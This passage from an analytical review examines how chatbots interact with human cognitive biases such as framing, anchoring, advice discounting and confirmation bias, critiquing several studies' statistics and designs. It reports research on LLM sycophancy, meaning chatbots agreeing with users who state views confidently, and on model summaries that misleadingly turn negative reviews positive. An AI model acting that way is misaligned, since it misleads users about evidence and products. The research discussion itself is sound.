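On Kahneman's account, the cognitive load of remembering numbers should make the biases stronger. Pilli and Nallur cite psychology experiments in which load strengthened framing effects, and they report the same for two of their own tasks. The effect of risky-choice framing rose from 0.21 to 0.73, and that of goal framing rose from 0.23 to 0.57. The effect of attribute framing fell slightly, and the status quo effects hardly changed.

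The reported significance of these increases rests on confidence intervals that are too narrow. The standard error of h for two groups of n₁ and n₂ people is

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The risky-choice task had 177 participants in four groups, or about 44 per group, so each h has a standard error of √(1/44 + 1/44) ≈ 0.21. A 95% interval should extend about 0.42 on either side of h, but the intervals Pilli and Nallur report extend only about 0.21. Their other paper gives intervals twice as wide for the status quo tasks with the same participants. The p-values also conflict with the narrow intervals. For goal framing after the simple chat, the interval of 0.019 to 0.432 excludes zero, so the p-value should be below 0.05, but the reported value is 0.388.

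With the wider intervals, the evidence for the load effect weakens. The difference between two values of h has a standard error of √(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.30. For risky-choice framing,

(0.730 − 0.205) / 0.30 ≈ 1.7,

and for goal framing,

(0.567 − 0.225) / 0.30 ≈ 1.1.

Both are below the usual threshold of 1.96, while the paper reports 3.53 and 2.29. The effects were significant after the complex chat and not after the simple one, but that alone does not show that load matters, because two results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold without differing reliably from each other.

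The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Pilli and Nallur planned for about 42 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized bias, but detecting a change in a bias takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase they observed for goal framing, they would have needed about 270 people per group, roughly six times as many as they had.

Pilli and Nallur predicted that load would strengthen status quo bias, but they rejected that hypothesis. The weak evidence of an increase in their 2025 study did not replicate in the larger sample. They suggest that a choice between two options may be too simple for load to matter, and that people faced with many options might stick with the current one. They call this speculative and did not test it.

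### From a scripted bot to an open conversation

Pilli and Nallur's bot ran on GPT-4o mini, an LLM, but they fully scripted both the earlier chat and the choice problem. They acknowledge that the sudden change of subject and the lack of open-ended dialogue made the exchange less natural. Participants were in effect answering a questionnaire one message at a time. It is still useful to know that status quo bias appears in this format, because a company's customer service bot may work in much the same way. But no group answered the same problems on an ordinary form, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a chatbot makes the biases stronger or weaker. Comparing the results with a 1980s study of American students does not help much, because the participants differ too.

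A real conversation could weaken a frame. The user in the tunnel problem could ask what happens to the other 75 people and would then see both descriptions. An employee choosing between two jobs could ask for a comparison that ignores which one they already have. Pilli and Nallur excluded 63 people from the status quo analysis for using external tools, which made the data cleaner but removed people who behaved as many chatbot users would.

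A chatbot could also strengthen a user's frame or introduce one. A user who writes "I'd hate to lose my current plan" has framed the choice as a loss, and an LLM that repeats the phrase could reinforce that frame. LLMs also show a preference for the status quo in some tests, so a model might recommend keeping the current option to a user who already leans that way.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) is the closest test of live help, though it did not test framing or status quo bias. In the study, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through four scenarios designed to trigger other known biases, such as the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. Some participants had no AI support, some could click to get advice, some saw the advice automatically, and some saw advice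 that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce biases, but how well it did so depended on the bias and on how it offered help. The same design would suit framing and status quo bias well, for example by letting some participants in the college job problem question an LLM before choosing.

### When a summary changes the tone of a review

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the frames. An LLM can also create a frame unintentionally when its summary of a text sounds more positive or negative than the original. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that models changed the sentiment of a text in 26.42% of cases. They also report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an LLM's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

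Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) added a buying experiment to their paper after a reviewer objected that the submitted version never tested whether altered summaries affect anyone's decisions. Some participants read the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, and others read summaries in which a model had turned them positive. Those who read the summaries chose the product about 84% of the time, compared with about 52% for those who read the originals, and were willing to pay 4.5% more. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the experiment had 70 participants from Prolific, who chose between two manufacturers of products such as kettles, water filters and video doorbells.

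The "32%" is the difference between 84% and 52% in percentage points. In relative terms, the summaries made a purchase about 62% more likely. The reported chi-squared of 78 implies roughly 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. The chi-squared test assumes independent choices, but choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the test overstates the certainty of the result. A gap of 32 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

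The selection of summaries matters more. Every summary in the experiment had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and this was rare in the data that Alessa and colleagues first published. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, had four models each summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Only about 4% of the summaries made this error. The most common change went the other way, from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 32 points, the average increase is

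0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 percentage points,

and summaries that tone down praise may cancel some or all of it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a summary misleads in a particular direction, and the 32 points should not be read as the effect of AI summaries in general.

Even the 4% is uncertain, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the sentiment of each text. Its labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time in a check of 500 Amazon reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, it would report a change in about 15% of review-summary pairs even if no summary changed the sentiment. Three of the four models had similar rates on Amazon reviews, from 14.5% to 16%. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, since GPT-4o-mini may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, and some customers give stars that don't match what they wrote. Two newer models that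 Alessa and colleagues added later changed the sentiment of Amazon reviews in 26.5% and 27.8% of cases, which is harder to attribute to labelling errors.

Alessa and colleagues call this framing bias, but many of the altered summaries also changed the facts available to the reader. ScienceBlog describes a review of a Samsung tablet that begins with praise and ends with the customer returning it over problems with storage, connections and the battery. The model's summary presented these faults as minor drawbacks. Someone who buys the tablet after reading that summary has made a reasonable decision from bad information. To test for a framing effect, the experimenters would need to compare two summaries with the same facts but different tones. A comparison group that read accurate summaries would also help, because a short, tidy paragraph may be more persuasive than a rambling review, whatever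 its tone.

The reviewer also pointed out that human summarisers choose what to emphasise too, and that the paper did not compare them with the models. Alessa and colleagues answered that companies use LLMs at a scale no human team could match, so the practical question is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shop deciding whether to add summaries to its website, but it does not address whether human-written summaries would inform customers better.

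### Steering people on purpose

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people towards one without removing the others. Pilli and Nallur give the example of Square, a payment app in which customers who don't want to tip have to select "no tipping". This arrangement has increased tips, even where people rarely tipped before. A chatbot could do the same by asking "Shall I add the usual 15%?" The nudge may work through status quo bias, but also because the customer takes "usual" as information about what others pay, or doesn't want to look mean.

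Experiments on nudging by voice have the same difficulty. Kalashnikova and colleagues (2024) studied ecological opinions using some nudges that appealed to reflection and others that appealed to emotion. The nudges drew on status quo bias, the wish to avoid regret and the wish to conform. According to Pilli and Nallur, the machines shifted opinions more than the human speakers did. Because this result compares speakers, we can't attribute the change to status quo bias without knowing how opinions moved when the same speaker made the same case without mentioning the current state of affairs. People may also tell a robot that they care about recycling without recycling more.

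The sharing game that Ali Mehenni and colleagues (2021) used with primary school children was a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to share with another who has no say. Authority bias may explain why the artificial partners had more influence than the human one, but so may novelty, since children are more used to adults asking them to share than to talking robots. If novelty was the cause, the effect should fade as children get used to the machine, but a first encounter can't show whether it does. The finding is still a reason for caution with talking toys and tutors, because children are less able than adults to recognise an attempt to influence them.

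In the experiment by Dubiel and colleagues (2024), listeners trusted the higher-quality synthetic voice more, and it influenced their choices. In principle, changing the voice is a cleaner test of bias than changing the wording, because a pleasant voice carries no information about the option it describes. The main alternative explanation is that listeners preferred the option they could understand more easily. An experimenter could check this by asking them to repeat the details of both options before choosing. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that voice quality could serve as a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. A company could use it without making false claims, and users could not detect it from a transcript.

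## Anchoring and egocentric bias

Anchoring can pull a user's estimate towards a number that a chatbot mentions, even if the number is irrelevant to the question. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

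Anchoring on the wheel's number is a bias because the number appears random. Collins (2025) points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that when a person picks the number, the listener may assume there was a reason for it, and a number picked for a reason is worth taking into account.

### The anchoring index

The anchoring index expresses the effect as a fraction of the distance between the anchors:

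anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) ≈ 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

In an invented example, a chatbot asks 100 people whether a new boiler costs more or less than £1,500, and asks another 100 the same question with £4,500. Everyone then estimates the price. If the median estimates are £2,400 and £3,300, the anchoring index is the £900 difference between them divided by the £3,000 difference between the anchors, or 0.30.

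The index does not show which anchor moved estimates more. To measure each anchor's effect, experimenters need a calibration group that gives estimates without an anchor. If that group puts the boiler at £2,800, the low anchor lowered estimates by £400 out of a possible £1,300 (31%), and the high anchor raised them by £500 out of a possible £1,700 (29%). Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, also used a calibration group to choose the anchors, placing them at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers. Setting anchors by percentile lets researchers pool results from questions about very different quantities.

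Anchoring affects experts too. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a difference of about 36% of the gap between the demands. A computer science student played the prosecutor, so the demand lacked the information a real prosecutor's might carry.

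Anchors can change people's estimates without changing their decisions. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' judgements of risk, but the doctors chose the same treatments whichever anchor they had seen. A chatbot may therefore shift a user's guess about the price of a boiler without affecting which boiler they buy.

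### Anchors and LLM answers

The 2025 experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team included an anchoring task. Participants said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below an anchor of either 100 or 50,000, which they were told was random, and then estimated the number. The true figure is about 9,900. Without a chatbot, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher with the high anchor than with the low one, an anchoring index of 0.48 (the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors). In a group that had to message an LLM before answering, the difference was only 2,000, an index of 0.04.

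However, the LLM could tell people the number of births, and someone who copies a correct figure is no longer estimating. The result shows that a good source of facts makes an anchor irrelevant, not that people resist anchors better after talking to an LLM. A fairer test would use a question with no figure to look up, such as what a stranger would pay for a used sofa.

Participants who had to use a chatbot were also more likely to drop out. In that group 70% finished, compared with 94% in the group without one. If those who dropped out were the most inclined to guess from the number in front of them, their absence made the chatbot look more helpful than it was. That could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

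In another task, participants chose between a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription. When the Behavioural Insights Team tested the chatbot, it sometimes described the higher price as an anchor meant to mislead, which nudged people towards the cheaper subscription. The Team considers this a misuse of the concept of anchoring.

In the births task the anchor came from the questionnaire, but an LLM could also supply one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a used car is worth and is told £6,000. They then learn that the gearbox is failing, and lower their offer only to £5,700. This looks like anchoring, but the chatbot's answer was also advice, so the user had some reason to stay close to it.

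Collins makes this objection to an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), which used a statistical model, not a chatbot. Participants predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing the model's prediction. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and arranged the practice trials to match. In the main task, they reversed some of the model's predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Participants who had more time disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, which Rastogi and colleagues interpreted as reduced anchoring.

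Collins replies that it is reasonable to trust a model after being told, and then shown, that it is right 85% of the time. Participants also could not partly adjust a prediction that was either pass or fail. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish people who adjusted too little from people who deferred to the model unless they saw a clear reason not to. In a second experiment, the conditions that led participants to reject more of the wrong predictions also led them to reject more of the right ones.

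To show that an LLM's first figure anchors people, an experimenter would have to use a figure that users know is uninformative. The chatbot could say that it is picking a random price, ask whether a car is worth more or less than that, and then ask for an estimate. The Behavioural Insights Team's births question already has this form, so the chatbot would only need to ask it.

### Raters who see an example

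*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) is about people who rate chatbots, not people who use them. Developers rely on these raters because the common automatic scores, which count the words a chatbot's reply shares with a reference reply, correlate poorly with human ratings.

The 77 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read 50 short Reddit conversations, each with three possible next replies written by three different language models. Participants rated how readable each reply was (easy to understand, fluent and grammatical) and how coherent (relevant to the topic and context), using any number they liked. As an anchor, some also saw the reply that a real Reddit user had written, marked with a score of 100 for both qualities. The experimenters also varied whether the two questions appeared on one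 screen or on separate screens.

Santhanam and colleagues measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation. It is close to 1 when differences between replies account for nearly all the variation in the ratings, and close to 0 when differences between raters are much larger than differences between replies.

| Condition | People | Average rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
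|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, no example | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen, example scored 100 | 22 | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, no example | 18 | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens, example scored 100 | 19 | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Raters who saw the example gave higher scores, closer to 100. They also agreed with each other more in every comparison except readability on separate screens, so in three of the four. The full index can't be calculated from only one anchor, but the raters who saw no example can serve as the calibration group. On one screen, the example moved the average score (72.94 − 58.92)/(100 − 58.92) ≈ 0.34 of the way to 100, and on separate screens 0.20 of the way.

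The rise in scores depends heavily on a few slow raters. On one screen, people who finished faster than the overall average of 57 minutes gave mean ratings of 73.53 with the example and 71.19 without it. Slower people gave mean ratings of 72.35 with the example and 39.65 without it, but only seven of them rated without it. (One of the paper's tables lists 11, but the overall mean of 58.92 is consistent only with seven.) Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the high agreement among fast raters may be a sign of anchoring, but the example barely changed their scores.

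### Better ratings or a shared error?

Ribeiro and colleagues count the effect as a benefit of anchoring and write that it led to better ratings. But raters can agree and all be wrong, so whether the extra agreement is an improvement depends on how the example affected their ratings.

Telling raters that a human reply scores 100 may have given them a common unit of measurement. Without one, one rater's 50 may mean the same as another's 80. If so, the rise in the average readability score from 59 to 73 reflects a change of scale, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, rather than an error. Replies have no true readability score to compare the ratings with, so the higher scores alone do not show a bias.

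Raters may also have treated the example as the standard for a good reply. For example, someone might say that their bicycle has been stolen, and the example reply might ask where it happened. One model also asks where, and another offers sympathy. Both replies fit, but raters may all prefer the first because it resembles the example they have just read. They would then agree with one another because they had all adopted one Reddit user's idea of a good answer.

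The results fit both accounts. Agreement rose most for coherence on separate screens, from 0.15 to 0.73. Without the example, these raters seem to have had little shared idea of what coherence meant. The example may have given them one, but the data don't show whether it was a good one. Santhanam and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the number or the text caused the effects, because the two always appeared together. They call the study exploratory and did not preregister it.

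It would help to show some raters the score of 100 without the text, and to give different raters different example replies. If the same model ranked first whichever example people saw, the anchor would be harmless for comparing models. Santhanam and colleagues average the ratings over all three models and don't report whether the example changed the models' ranking. For qualities with an outside standard, such as factual accuracy, researchers could check directly whether anchored raters are more often right.

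Scores from evaluations with different anchors are not comparable. A company that tested last year's chatbot without an example and this year's with one could see a 14-point gain even if the chatbot had not improved.

### Spoken search, where answers come one after another

An order effect occurs when the order of items changes the conclusions people draw from them. Speech may be especially prone to this because the listener cannot glance back. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* that a listener might take in only the first few sentences of an answer and rely heavily on those. Memory could also favour the end of the answer, which is freshest when the listener decides, so anchoring and memory can predict opposite order effects.

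Ji and colleagues propose studying this with spoken arguments for and against a disputed claim, for example that a universal basic income is good for society. They recommend choosing topics on which people hold only mild opinions and covering the same subtopics, such as tax or health care, on both sides. A hidden human operator could play the part of the search system. To detect bias, researchers could test which arguments people remember and look at how they rephrase their questions, since someone who asks "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" reveals a belief. Ji and colleagues also propose recording tone of voice, brain activity and the skin's electrical conductance, in place of the eye-tracking and click records that researchers use to study on-screen search.

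In a pilot, Ji and colleagues used some of these instruments on seven people, who listened to search results of about a minute each. Brain activity and skin conductance differed between a topic that listeners found easy and one they found hard. But the pilot did not vary the order or slant of the results, so it provides no evidence about bias. Ji and colleagues write that it is unclear whether biases have a directly observable effect on bodily signals such as skin conductance.

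In a later study, *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which people encounter speech and text affects their attitudes. They gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on a disputed topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. The page and the podcast shared a stance, which was supportive, opposed or balanced. People who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes slightly more than those who saw the search results first. Order should not have mattered, since both groups received the same two sources. The result does not show that the first argument within a spoken answer has an advantage, and participants could not question the podcast as they could a chatbot.

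In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), an experiment with on-screen search, participants made three queries on a debated topic, and the first accounted for about half of all the change in their attitudes. This could reflect anchoring, but people also learn the most new information from the first results. Only swapping the results of the first and third queries would show whether position mattered.

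Consumer researchers have compared listening with reading more directly, and their findings suggest that memory explains the difference better than anchoring does. According to *Not-so Easy Listening*, which reports fifteen experiments, people who shop by voice find it harder to tell options apart. They choose the recommended item more often, but also put off choosing more often. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* reports five experiments with 6,103 people, who followed recommendations more often when they heard them than when they read them, whether the voice was human or automated. Following a recommendation because the alternatives are hard to remember may be sensible, depending on who is recommending.

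The difficulty can help or hurt a seller. In an experiment described in Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, a snack bar was out of stock and the shop offered a clearly better one. Listeners accepted it less often than readers did, apparently because they could not keep the old bar's details in mind. In a follow-up test, stating the comparison outright helped, for instance by saying that the new product has 10 more grams of protein. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, found that people chose expensive upgrades more often when dealing with a voice-operated bot, and they also attribute this to the mental load of listening. The two findings are compatible if an upgrade's benefit is easy to grasp by itself, but a substitute's merits are clear only in comparison with the original.

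None of these experiments varied the order of arguments or options within a spoken conversation, so the central proposal of Ji and colleagues is still untested. An experimenter could have a voice assistant read out the same three hotels in different orders and count how often people choose each one. Users may reasonably assume that an assistant puts its best suggestion first, so the assistant should also say that the order is random.

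### Two meanings of "egocentric bias"

Ribeiro and colleagues group two studies under one definition of egocentric bias, but the studies concern different things. Hayashi and colleagues (2012) studied how people interpret a partner's words. A speaker and a listener often see different things, and the listener should consider only what both know about. Egocentric bias in this sense means interpreting the words from one's own viewpoint instead. Suppose a shopping chatbot writes "I can cancel your second order". It has told the user that its list is sorted by date, but the user has sorted the orders on their screen by price. A user who says yes, thinking of the second order on the screen, cancels the wrong one. Researchers can measure the bias as the share of such ambiguous messages that people interpret from their own viewpoint.

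In the experiment, one person worked with several virtual agents that had different perspectives. Ribeiro and colleagues report that behaviour consistent with the bias decreased, but they do not say by how much. They also note that the egocentric shortcut sometimes resolves an ambiguity. If the user's screen and the chatbot's list are in the same order, reading the message from one's own viewpoint causes no misunderstanding.

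Pfeuffer and colleagues (2019) studied advice using a judge-advisor system, in which a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. Here egocentric bias means giving the advice too little weight, which is called discounting. Ribeiro and colleagues switch to this sense when they discuss their findings, warning that egocentric bias can make an agent's advice less effective.

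The two biases can occur separately. One user may understand which order the chatbot means and still ignore its advice to cancel it, while another may misread the message and follow the advice as they understood it. Evidence for one bias is therefore not evidence for the other, and a remedy for misreading, such as showing the user and the chatbot the same list of orders, would not reduce the discounting of advice.

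### The weight of advice

Researchers measure discounting with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that a flat would rent for £900 a month, a chatbot's estimate is £1,200, and the user settles on £990. The weight of advice is (990 − 900)/(1,200 − 900) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the chatbot's figure, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they split the difference. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. An average weight can also mislead. If half of the users copy the chatbot's figure and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if every user had split the difference.

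A weight of 0.3 is a bias only if the chatbot deserved more. If the errors of the user and the chatbot are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

(user's typical error)² / [(user's typical error)² + (chatbot's typical error)²],

where the typical error is the standard deviation. If the user is typically off by £150 and the chatbot by £50, the best weight is 22,500/(22,500 + 2,500) = 0.9, and a user who gives it only 0.3 is discounting heavily. With a weight of 0.3 the final estimate is typically off by about £106, and with 0.9 by about £47. But if the chatbot is typically off by £300, the best weight is 0.2, and the same user is trusting it too much.

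Anchoring keeps users too close to the chatbot's figure when they see it first, while discounting keeps them too close to their own estimate when they commit to one first. In the rental example, users who see £1,200 before forming a view might settle on £1,110, while users who first write down £900 might settle on £990. Both groups have the same information and stay near whichever number came first, so discounting could partly be anchoring on one's own estimate. Another plausible cause is that people know the reasons behind their own guess but not those behind the chatbot's.

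An experimenter could compare the two by randomly varying whether users see the chatbot's figure before or after they make their own estimate. Users who see the figure first have no initial estimate to put into the formula, so that estimate would have to come from a third group that never sees the figure.

Collins argues that people usually move too far from good advice rather than too little. In data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), some participants who had chosen to use a statistical model could change ten of its forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts worse on average. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The meta-analysis is weaker support, because a skilled person who follows a poor system can also do worse than they would alone. Neither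 result is specific to chatbots, and people might give more weight to a chatbot's advice than to a bare number because the chatbot explains it fluently.

If users are asked for their own estimate before they see the chatbot's, a bad figure from the chatbot would sway them somewhat less, but they would probably also make less use of a good one.

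## Confirmation bias and the chatbot that agrees

A user's confirmation bias and a chatbot's sycophancy can each leave the user more certain than the evidence warrants. Someone who suspects that fluoride in tap water is harmful may ask only about its dangers, which is confirmation bias. The chatbot may then agree that fluoride is dangerous because the user seems to think so, which is sycophancy. An experiment that measures only how much more certain users become can't show which of the two was responsible.

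The usual reference for confirmation bias is a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, and Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, are among those who cite it. In their definition, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, separate searching for, interpreting and remembering information, and each part needs its own measure:

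| Part | In a chat about fluoride | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Biased questions | The user asks "Why is fluoride harmful?" instead of "Is fluoride harmful?" | Share of questions that favour the user's view, minus the share that go against it |
| Biased reading | The user accepts a weak study that found harm and picks holes in a stronger one that found none | Ratings of agreeing and disagreeing answers, or attitudes before and after the chat |
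| Biased memory | A week later, the user remembers the risks the chatbot listed but not the reassurances | Share of agreeing and disagreeing points that the user recalls |

The question "Why is fluoride harmful?" presupposes that fluoride is harmful, so a chatbot that answers it as asked will list harms even if it has no tendency to flatter. Wording can also make chatbots more sycophantic. According to TechRadar's *Chatbots respond not just to what you ask, but how you ask*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that chatbots agree more with users who state a view confidently than with users who ask a question.

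### Do people ask chatbots more one-sided questions?

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, the best-known experiment on biased questions, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Forty people used a conventional search engine, 38 used a chatbot running on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents: 18 supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and 9 neutral.

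Everyone made at least three queries. Two researchers, who did not know which system a query came from, sorted them by whether they fitted the view the person had stated beforehand. The measure was

confirmatory querying = (queries for the user's view − queries against it) / all queries.

Someone with three queries for and two against scores 20%.

| Outcome | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
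|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude change towards the existing view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Essay sentences for the existing view, minus those against | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Agreement with a like-minded article, minus agreement with an opposing one (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Trust in a like-minded article, minus trust in an opposing one (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

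The difference in querying is statistically reliable but small in absolute terms. Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15% means roughly one extra confirming question for every two people.

Some of the difference may come from the form of the query. People type keywords into a search engine, and a query like "student loan forgiveness" reveals no opinion, but they write to a chatbot in sentences, which often reveal what they think. One participant's question about student debt included a complaint that American colleges were greedy and overpriced.

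The people using the search engine may also have been selective at a later step. On average they clicked on 4.48 articles that shared their view and 3.28 that opposed it. If we leave out neutral articles and apply the same formula, we get

(4.48 − 3.28) / (4.48 + 3.28) ≈ 15%,

about the same as the chatbot users' score for questions. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary has no list of articles to pick from, so the same preference may simply show up earlier, in the question.

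The extra one-sided questions had no detectable effect on attitudes or essays. Chatbot users did favour the like-minded article more strongly, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a form of polarisation. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the unchanged attitudes and nearly identical essays, and people normally agree more with an article that shares their view. The trust ratings are better evidence of bias, but only the chatbot with sources differed reliably from the search engine on that measure.

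A newer comparison also found little effect on beliefs. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people learned about debated topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Of the chatbot users, 66.3% kept the same attitude, and the proportions whose attitudes strengthened, weakened or reversed were similar with both tools. Average certainty was 4.37 with the chatbot and 4.36 with the search engine.

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues watched 30 adults research science-related dilemmas on both Google and Bing Chat in the summer of 2023, then interviewed them. The same 16 people showed confirmation bias on both. One man believed that only reusable utensils were acceptable. After reading favourable information about disposable bamboo ones, he said he had to find some disadvantages. He searched Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages" and asked Bing Chat for the same thing in a full sentence. (A dozen participants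 also trusted Bing Chat because it was a machine, which none did with Google.)

The same people showed the bias on both platforms, which suggests that it came from them and not from the chatbot. But they researched the same topic on both, one after the other, so they could have carried a question over from the first search to the second. The researcher who coded the sessions had also helped observe and interview the participants, and so knew how each person had behaved on the other platform. The study recorded only whether people showed the bias, so it doesn't conflict with Sharma's finding that people ask a chatbot more one-sided questions.

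A one-sided question can be reasonable. A woman in the study who opposed giving Ritalin to children asked Bing Chat about the drug's side effects, which is a sensible question about any medicine. Her reaction to the answers is better evidence of bias. She dismissed an official health website's account of medical advice supporting Ritalin, said nothing had changed her opinion, and recommended natural alternatives.

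Across a series of studies, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people search narrowly on both Google and ChatGPT, and that the narrow answers leave their beliefs largely intact. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had limited success, so better questions may be hard to teach. People revised their beliefs more when a search engine or chatbot gave broader answers than they had asked for. For example, a chatbot asked why fluoride is harmful could also explain at what doses it is safe.

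### Reading the answer

To measure biased reading, researchers need to show people answers that agree and disagree with their views, whatever they ask. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) did this with screenshots of ChatGPT answering questions about political subjects such as gun laws and abortion. The researchers had instructed the model to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with or without three citations. The analysis covered 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative. Each saw six answers and rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

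Participants rated their trust in the chatbot's performance at about 4.6 when its answer challenged their politics, and 0.55 points higher when it confirmed them. For moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill, the gap was 0.97 points. Citations made no reliable difference, whether or not the answer agreed with the participant. However, participants saw only screenshots, so they could not open a source that might have persuaded them.

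Moderate answers earned about as much trust as confirming ones, so readers seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded agreement. They marked down mainly the other side's answers rather than all one-sided answers, which suggests a bias unless the other side's answers were worse. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate. They also inferred people's beliefs from their general politics, so a conservative who supports stricter gun laws would be counted as challenged by an answer that favoured them.

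The before-and-after method measures how much the same text changes the opinions of people with different views. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read summaries of historical events and then gave their opinions on labour strikes and school curricula. Summaries with a conservative slant mainly changed the opinions of readers who already leaned conservative. That is consistent with biased reading, but liberal readers may also have known more facts that counted against the summaries.

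A rise in confidence after a chatbot agrees is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it looks. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment on self-diagnosis in which participants choose a diagnosis and then hear an AI confirm or contradict it in a human-like or machine-like voice. The researchers measure changes of diagnosis, shifts in confidence and response times. One prediction, listed under confirmation bias, is that confidence will shift more positively after the AI confirms the diagnosis than after it contradicts it.

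Someone reasoning correctly would show the same pattern. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that she has a cold and not an allergy, so her odds are 1.5 to 1. An AI that is right 80% of the time, and that does not know her opinion, also says it is a cold. It is four times as likely to say so if she has a cold as if she doesn't, and Bayes' rule gives

1.5 × 4 = 6, or 86% sure.

If the chatbot says allergy, the odds of a cold fall to 1.5/4 = 0.375, and she should be only 27% sure it's a cold. Her confidence should rise when the chatbot agrees with her and fall when it disagrees. She shows a bias if her confidence goes well above 86% after agreement or stays well above 27% after disagreement.

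### Remembering the conversation

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues include memory in their definition of confirmation bias, but they coded only how people searched and how they judged what they found. The essays in Sharma's study come closer to a memory test, because participants wrote them on a separate page after the search. But an essay also reflects what the writer wants to argue, so someone may remember opposing points and leave them out.

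In a simple, direct test, the chatbot could give everyone the same five arguments for a position and five against, and a week later the experimenter could ask people to list all they remember. Someone who lists four arguments for their own view and two against it has a recall gap of 40 percentage points. The test would need to include people on both sides, in case one side's arguments are more memorable.

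In everyday use, people depend less on their own memory of a conversation because they can reread what the chatbot wrote. But some chatbots store information about their users and use it in later conversations. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, the registration of a trial at University College London, describes a plan to test how this affects beliefs. Participants discuss politics with an AI interviewer and then predict future events with an AI's help. A chatbot with memory may give answers that fit what the user said before. Users who don't allow for this may behave as if they had confirmation bias, even if they weigh each answer fairly.

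### Sycophancy without a biased user

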